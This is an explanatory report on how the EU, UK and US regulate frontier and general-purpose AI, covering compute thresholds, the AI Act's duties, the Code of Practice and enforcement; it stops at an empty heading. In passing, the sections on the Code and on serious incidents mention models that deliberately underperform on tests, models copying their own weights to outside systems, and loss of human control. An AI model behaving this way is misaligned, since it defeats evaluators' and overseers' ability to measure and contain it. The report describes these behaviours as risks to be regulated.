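# Regulating frontier and general-purpose AI in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

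## What is being regulated, and what legal tools are available?

Frontier AI regulation is the laws, agreements and executive measures that governments apply to the companies developing the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union has a statute, the AI Act of 2024, that puts duties directly on developers. The United Kingdom relies on its existing regulators and on a government institute that tests models with the developers' consent. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so presidents have acted by executive order and some states have passed their own laws.

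Earlier proposals for AI law mostly concerned particular uses. For example, software that ranks job applicants can discriminate, and legislators can write rules for it without considering the technology in much detail. This approach works less well for large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. A single model can draft contracts, write software and explain chemistry, and thousands of firms may build products on it for purposes its developer never considered.

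### Models, systems, providers and deployers

An AI model is the trained core of the technology. It consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the architecture that arranges them. An AI system is what people use, and it combines a model with components such as a chat window, content filters and search tools. According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that precedes the binding articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

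Article 3 of the Act defines providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Suppose a software firm uses one of OpenAI's models to build a CV-screening tool, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire cashiers. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider", in the Act's terms), and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

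The case for regulating OpenAI in this example, and not only the other two, is largely that it knows more about the model. The software firm did not choose the training data and cannot see most of what OpenAI learned in testing. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that downstream providers need a good understanding of a model to build it into products and to meet their own legal duties. Another reason is developers' bargaining power. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to spot or prevent harm.

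Disputes do not always fit neatly into the distinction between AI models and AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew the material out. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may well have stayed in the model. Sun and colleagues also found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in the literature and official documents, against 43 for "AI model", so the model, the newer object of regulation, is also the less settled one. The AI Act covers both, with one set of rules for general-purpose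 models and another for "high-risk" systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing.

### "General-purpose" and "frontier"

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different products. A company cannot easily check its own model against that wording, so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model can meet this rule and still not be general-purpose, for example if its training took 10^24 operations but it can only transcribe speech. The threshold corresponds to a typical model with about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

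"Frontier AI" refers to the top of that range, but there is no agreed threshold for it. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art, but also covers systems. California's legislature set a threshold of 10^26 operations. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several of these definitions, along with the view that the term is simply hype.

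In practice, almost every frontier model is a general-purpose model, but most general-purpose models are far less capable. The EU category closest to the frontier model is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act ties that risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the British definition. Under a relative definition, a model can stop being a frontier model merely because competitors have overtaken it, but it remains a general-purpose model and stays above any fixed number of operations that it once crossed.

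### Training compute

Those numbers measure training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is a total and not a speed, much as a car's mileage differs from its speedometer reading. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

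C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction.

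Two hypothetical dense models show the scale. The bottom row uses the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples for Nvidia's H100 chips.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
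| H100 chips for a ten-week training run | about 6,000 | about 60,000 |

Model A's training compute is close to that of GPT-4, released in 2023, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Model B's is slightly above Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 of 2025, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative because developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly. Both models exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, but only Model B exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

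The total depends partly on a legal choice about what to count. The Commission expects providers to include fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating private synthetic data. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, more surprisingly, the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in a provider's estimate, but an error of that size would not bring Model A below the EU threshold.

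*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using training compute in law. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when they are misused or fail. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and the reasons have become more pressing since they wrote.

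Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as algorithms improve. The UK government's 2023 paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. If that rate held, a developer could match Model B with Model A's compute after a little over three years, and the law would still treat the two models very differently. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers, for instance by reasoning at length or sampling many answers and keeping the best. Training thresholds do not capture this gain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a capability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute when it answers. The figures are illustrative, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points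 out that many such techniques reach a plateau, so an old model cannot reach the frontier just by using more compute.

Danger also depends on things that compute does not measure. A small model trained on biological data might help someone make a pathogen while scoring poorly on general tests, and a mediocre model with a billion users can do more harm than a far more capable one that stays in a laboratory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that adoption matters, and concludes that compute works best as an easily applied first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler had already recommended this use, and Ansari, though much more critical of the current thresholds, would keep them for it.

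### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Once a government has decided which developers to look at, it can choose among instruments of very different force.

1. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies pledged, among other things, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, as the Tony Blair Institute recounts in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).
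2. Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to a model on terms that the two negotiate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works this way.
3. A code of practice sets out detailed measures that companies may choose to adopt. The EU's code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it can use it to show that it meets the Act's binding duties.
4. A disclosure duty compels publication. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
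5. Incident reporting compels a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
6. A power to inspect lets the regulator obtain documents or examine the model itself, whether or not the company agrees. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
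7. A fine makes non-compliance expensive. For model providers in the EU the ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
8. Withdrawal from the market ends or restricts sales. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists this among the powers that the Commission gained in August 2026.
9. A licence requires permission in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 goes that far.

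The order reflects legal force, not usefulness. A government may learn more about a model from a testing agreement than from a document the company has published with its trade secrets removed, as SB 53 permits. Legislators can also combine instruments. For example, SB 53 leaves large developers to write their own safety frameworks but legally requires them to follow those frameworks.

### How each place makes law

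The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member states without national legislation. The Commission proposes regulations and amendments to them, and both the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must agree. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which postponed some of the Act's rules, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission's guidelines show how it intends to apply the Act, but the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret it.

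In the United Kingdom, a government that wants an AI law can usually pass one, because it normally holds a majority in the House of Commons and Commons rules give its business priority on most sitting days. The House of Lords can amend a bill and delay it, generally for about a year, but can rarely stop it. Bills from individual members rarely pass without the government's help. Parliamentary committees can investigate and make recommendations, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights did when it called for an AI bill in September 2026. The government must reply but need not agree. Acts of Parliament often leave technical detail, such as a compute threshold, to ministers or regulators.

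A proposal can fail at more points in the American system. A federal bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, then be signed by the president or win a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Opponents in the Senate can prolong debate indefinitely, known as a filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, though certain budget bills and other special cases are exempt from this requirement. Presidents can act faster by executive order, which instructs federal agencies within the limits of existing law, but a successor can revoke the order just as quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. States can also pass their own laws, and the think tank Brookings describes California as the test bed for frontier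 rules in the absence of federal action. Congress could displace such state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order but can direct agencies to challenge it.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
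- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose model providers begin to apply.
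- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order on state AI laws; New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- 27 July 2026: The AI Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers take effect.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.
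- 14 September 2026: The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill.
- 2 December 2026: The EU's ban on AI "nudification" systems takes effect.

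## What must developers of general-purpose AI models do under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every company that places such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Articles 51 to 56 set out these rules but leave most of the practical detail to the Code of Practice.

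### Duties of every provider

Article 53, which the European Commission publishes online in a version consolidated to July 2026, requires a provider to:

- draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
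- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must also offer downstream companies a separate document, without waiting for a request. For the CV-screening tool, OpenAI would have to tell the software firm what tasks the model is for, how to integrate it and what kinds of data it was trained on.

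The copyright policy must provide for detecting and respecting copyright holders' decisions to reserve their works from automated text and data mining. A 2019 EU directive lets them do this, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Of these documents, only the training summary has to be public.

The duties apply to providers wherever they are located, and a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A company can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. But if another firm then sells a system in the EU that contains the model, the European Commission regards that firm as the model's provider.

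Open-source developers have a partial exemption. They need not write the technical documentation or the guidance for downstream companies, or appoint an EU representative, as long as the model's weights are public and anyone may use, change and redistribute it for free. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because a model's weights reveal little about the data behind them. The Commission excludes licences that allow only research use or require companies with many users to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models probably do not qualify even though their weights are public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

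### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

Model A, the hypothetical language model with 200 billion parameters, is clearly a general-purpose model because its 1.8 × 10^25 training operations are 180 times the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23. A model below that figure can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long initial training on general data) as a single model. If the provider fine-tunes the model further, it updates the existing documentation and does not have to start again.

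Matters are different when another company does the fine-tuning. In the Commission's view, that company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative figure is a third of the original training compute, which for Model A is 6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a legal software firm fine-tunes Model A on 10 billion tokens of case law. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, this takes

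6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is less than a thousandth of the original total. The firm would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. If it did, it would owe the systemic-risk duties as well, because the Commission presumes that a heavily modified version of a systemic-risk model also carries systemic risk. If the firm could neither find out nor estimate Model A's training compute, it would use a third of 10^25 instead.

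The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. The threshold also misses some dangerous modifications. Fine-tuning with far less compute can remove a model's trained refusals to help with weapons or hacking. Responsibility for anticipating such tampering therefore falls mainly on the original provider.

### The presumption of systemic risk

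Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to be among the most advanced, and therefore to carry systemic risk. Model A is above that threshold, so under Article 52 its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies budget for large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. Model A's provider would therefore notify the Commission around the start of the ten-week run, perhaps months before any customer saw the model. It would report an estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how it calculated that figure.

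In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model should exceptionally be exempt from the classification. It must provide evidence, normally benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It cannot argue that filters and safety training make the model harmless, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a systemic risk, which the provider must continue to do.

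In late 2026, Model A's provider might have a reasonable case. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Training Model A took less than twice the threshold, and about an eighth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. But algorithms have improved since GPT-4, which took a similar amount of compute, so the case would depend heavily on the benchmarks. The provider must comply with the extra duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, though it can reverse the decision if the facts change.

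The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page lists the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, test results, user numbers and access to tools. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation therefore partly answers the objection that compute thresholds miss mediocre models with enormous numbers of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

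The threshold is becoming less selective. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reported that a handful of companies had systemic-risk models. The experts who drafted the Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its existing tools, such as raising the threshold, making the presumption faster to contest or measuring capability. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is still 10^25 in the text in force after the AI Omnibus. Until that changes, a growing number of companies with mid-range models must either take on the full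 set of duties or ask the Commission to release them.

### The extra duties

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

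The article does not list dangerous capabilities or set a pass mark or a deadline in days. The Commission's guidelines do clarify what counts as a serious incident. The term covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and cases where the model itself copies them out.

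### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

These duties were not in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which regulated AI by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added binding duties for what it called "foundation models" to its negotiating position of June 2023.

That November, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed the idea. In a joint paper, they argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France and Germany also had national developers to consider, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied against the rules.

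Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties for the most powerful models. On 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, they and the member states agreed on the two levels of duties now in the Act. The three governments still got much of what they wanted: the heavier duties started at a threshold that probably no European model had yet reached, open-source developers received their exemption, and providers could rely on codes to show compliance. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha later signed the resulting Code.

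### The Code of Practice

Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The Commission published it on 10 July, after three drafts (*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss). Independent experts wrote it, with comments from providers, civil society and academics.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories commit, among other things, to obey robots.txt files, which website owners use to keep automated crawlers out, and not to bypass paywalls. These two chapters are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is only for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Safety and Security chapter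 the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

A signatory to that chapter first adopts a framework, its general policy for deciding how much risk to accept. Before releasing a model, it goes through four steps.

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or to critical infrastructure.
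2. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a plausible attacker could, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Independent outside experts must normally run tests too.
3. It compares the results with "risk tiers", measurable levels of capability that it has defined in its framework. It has to leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
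4. It decides whether to proceed, and may do so only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Suppose Model A's provider has defined a tier for models that could guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. In tests with its filters switched off, Model A falls just short of that tier. Because of the safety margin, the provider may have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier. The provider could then add filters for dangerous biology questions, check whether determined users can get around them, and repeat the assessment. It could release the model if the remaining risk met its criteria.

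Companies write their own criteria, which is the obvious weakness here. A signatory must justify its tiers and include at least one that the model has not reached, but the Code does not set a level of risk that is unacceptable for everyone. A cautious company and a reckless one could both follow the four steps and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Much depends on how closely the AI Office reads the signatory's reasoning, which the signatory sets out in a Model Report along with test results and samples of the model's outputs.

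For Model A, the main deadlines under the Act and the Code would be as follows.

| Stage | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Complete the framework, then give the AI Office access within five business days |
| During development | Run lighter tests at points set in the framework |
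| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment |
| By release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| At least every six months after release | Update the report, if Model A is still among the provider's most capable models |

A provider can release a model on the day it submits the Model Report, without waiting for approval. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it first submits an interim version with the main reasons. The AI Office receives these documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The provider publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

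A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks than a model whose risks the provider has already found acceptable, and nothing else suggests that it is more dangerous. The provider can then skip the outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates.

The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code also sets specific deadlines for them. Each deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the count.

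| Incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later.

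### What signing changes

Signing the Code creates no new legal obligations. A company that breaks a promise in it can be fined only if it has also breached the Act. The Code also states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Signing the Code has practical benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is meant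 to be temporary. Once the EU has harmonised technical standards for these duties, providers that meet the standards will be legally presumed to comply, which is a stronger benefit than any the Code offers.

### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and several European developers, including Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Google signed the Code but said at the time that it still feared the Act and the Code would slow the development of AI in Europe.

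Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported the safety rules, but said other parts of the Act and the Code were very harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint has some basis, because the Act does not mention six-monthly reports or tiers of risk. But Meta has the same duties under the Act as other developers, and Article 55 is broad enough that the Commission could demand something similar from a company that has not signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also not on the list of signatories.

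### Before release and inside the company

The Act mainly regulates products on the market. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the whole Act. A university can therefore train an experimental model and write about it without notifying the AI Office.

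The boundary is harder to draw for frontier models. The duty to notify can arise before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and expects the provider to manage risk throughout. These duties are easy to reconcile with the exemption if the company intends to sell the model, but a company with no such plan could argue that it is not a provider because it has placed nothing on the market.

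A developer can place a model on the market just by using it internally. The Commission considers this to happen when the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, a bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans would be a provider, even if no customer used the model directly. Recital 97 of the Act exempts other purely internal uses, unless the model has systemic risk. The most difficult case is a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it for AI research. Whether such research is essential to the products the company sells is debatable, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

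The Code covers more of a company's internal activity than the Act's wording does. Signatories promise to apply the test of acceptable risk to developing a model and using it, including their own use, as well as to releasing it. They must protect unreleased weights from theft and isolate models so that the models cannot copy themselves to outside systems. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models.

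Even so, the report is due only when the model goes on the market. While a powerful model is still internal, the AI Office may have a notification and a general framework for months before it receives a detailed account of the risks. If the company never releases the model, the AI Office may never get that account unless it asks.

### Dates for new and older models

The duties applied immediately to models that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, has the later deadline. The Commission treats a model and any later versions the provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, so a company can apparently keep improving an older model for two years before it must comply in full.

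The Commission does not require providers to retrain these older models, or make them "unlearn" material, if information about the training data no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policies and training summaries.

Providers of new models also had a year before the Commission could enforce the duties. The Commission promised that, during that year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. Its powers to investigate and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026.

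## How is the EU enforcing these duties, and has it strengthened or loosened the Act?

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers over model providers took effect, the European Commission had sent companies formal questions but had not announced any evaluations, withdrawals or fines. The AI Omnibus, which took effect six days before those powers, loosened the Act for high-risk systems, delaying those rules by at least a year, but hardly changed the rules for general-purpose models.

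### From a question to a withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. The European Commission calls these a first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, it can demand the documentation that a provider must already keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

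Suppose the provider of Model A reports that the model gives no useful help with making pathogens, and the AI Office doubts this. The Office can ask for the full test records and an explanation of how hard the testers tried to get such help from the model.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without first requesting information. It can use independent experts.

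*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how such an evaluation works. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Evaluators can be given access to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can use. For Model A, this could mean a version without its safety filters. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the company could not see which questions they ask. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the past 12 months, and the provider can object to the choice.

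The Commission can then request changes, and it can fine a company that ignores a request. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the conditions differ for paperwork and for safety. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties whenever this is necessary and appropriate. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In the pathogen example, the AI Office would have to test Model A before the Commission could use this power to demand better filters, so a shortage of testers would also limit the Commission's ability to demand them.

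A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

The most drastic measures are to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 requires only that they be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission apparently need not complete an evaluation first. If a model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can comply by blocking access from the EU. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve much less, because the provider cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

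The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, must be urgent, and a first look at the evidence must point to a breach of the Act. The Commission added this power in the regulation, and the Act's own chapter on supervising model providers does not mention it, so a provider might well challenge such an order in court.

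### Fines

The Commission can fine a company without working through all these steps. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider that acted intentionally or negligently: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. A company could face a fine for one misleading answer, even if its model turned out to be safe.

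The ceiling, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, works out as follows for three companies.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Below €500 million in turnover, the maximum is the fixed amount, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For the company with €400 million, it is 3.75%. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. The 3% rate is still lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or the 4% in its data protection law.

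These are maximums. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that a March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days. The reply can run to 50 pages, excluding annexes, and the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions. If the company appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

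The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period. If a breach ends in October 2026 and the Commission sends its first request for information in October 2030, it has until October 2035 to impose a fine. The outer limit is ten years from the end of the breach (October 2036 in this example), plus any time the courts spend on a challenge.

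For models that were on the market before August 2025, the Commission's enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to the trade publication PPC Land. This matches the later compliance deadline for those models.

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The 60-member Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert allows the Commission to use any of its powers but does not oblige it to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

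The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced three further channels, all confidential:

- People who work with a provider of models or systems can report violations through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider through a dedicated channel.
- Anyone can use a complaint tool, but only against providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

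An ordinary user could therefore complain about ChatGPT as a system, but the complaint tool does not cover OpenAI's duties as the provider of the underlying model. For information about those, the AI Office depends more on the panel and on OpenAI's business customers and staff. Staff are probably the most valuable source, because the strongest evidence about a frontier model often stays inside the company.

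### What the Commission has done so far

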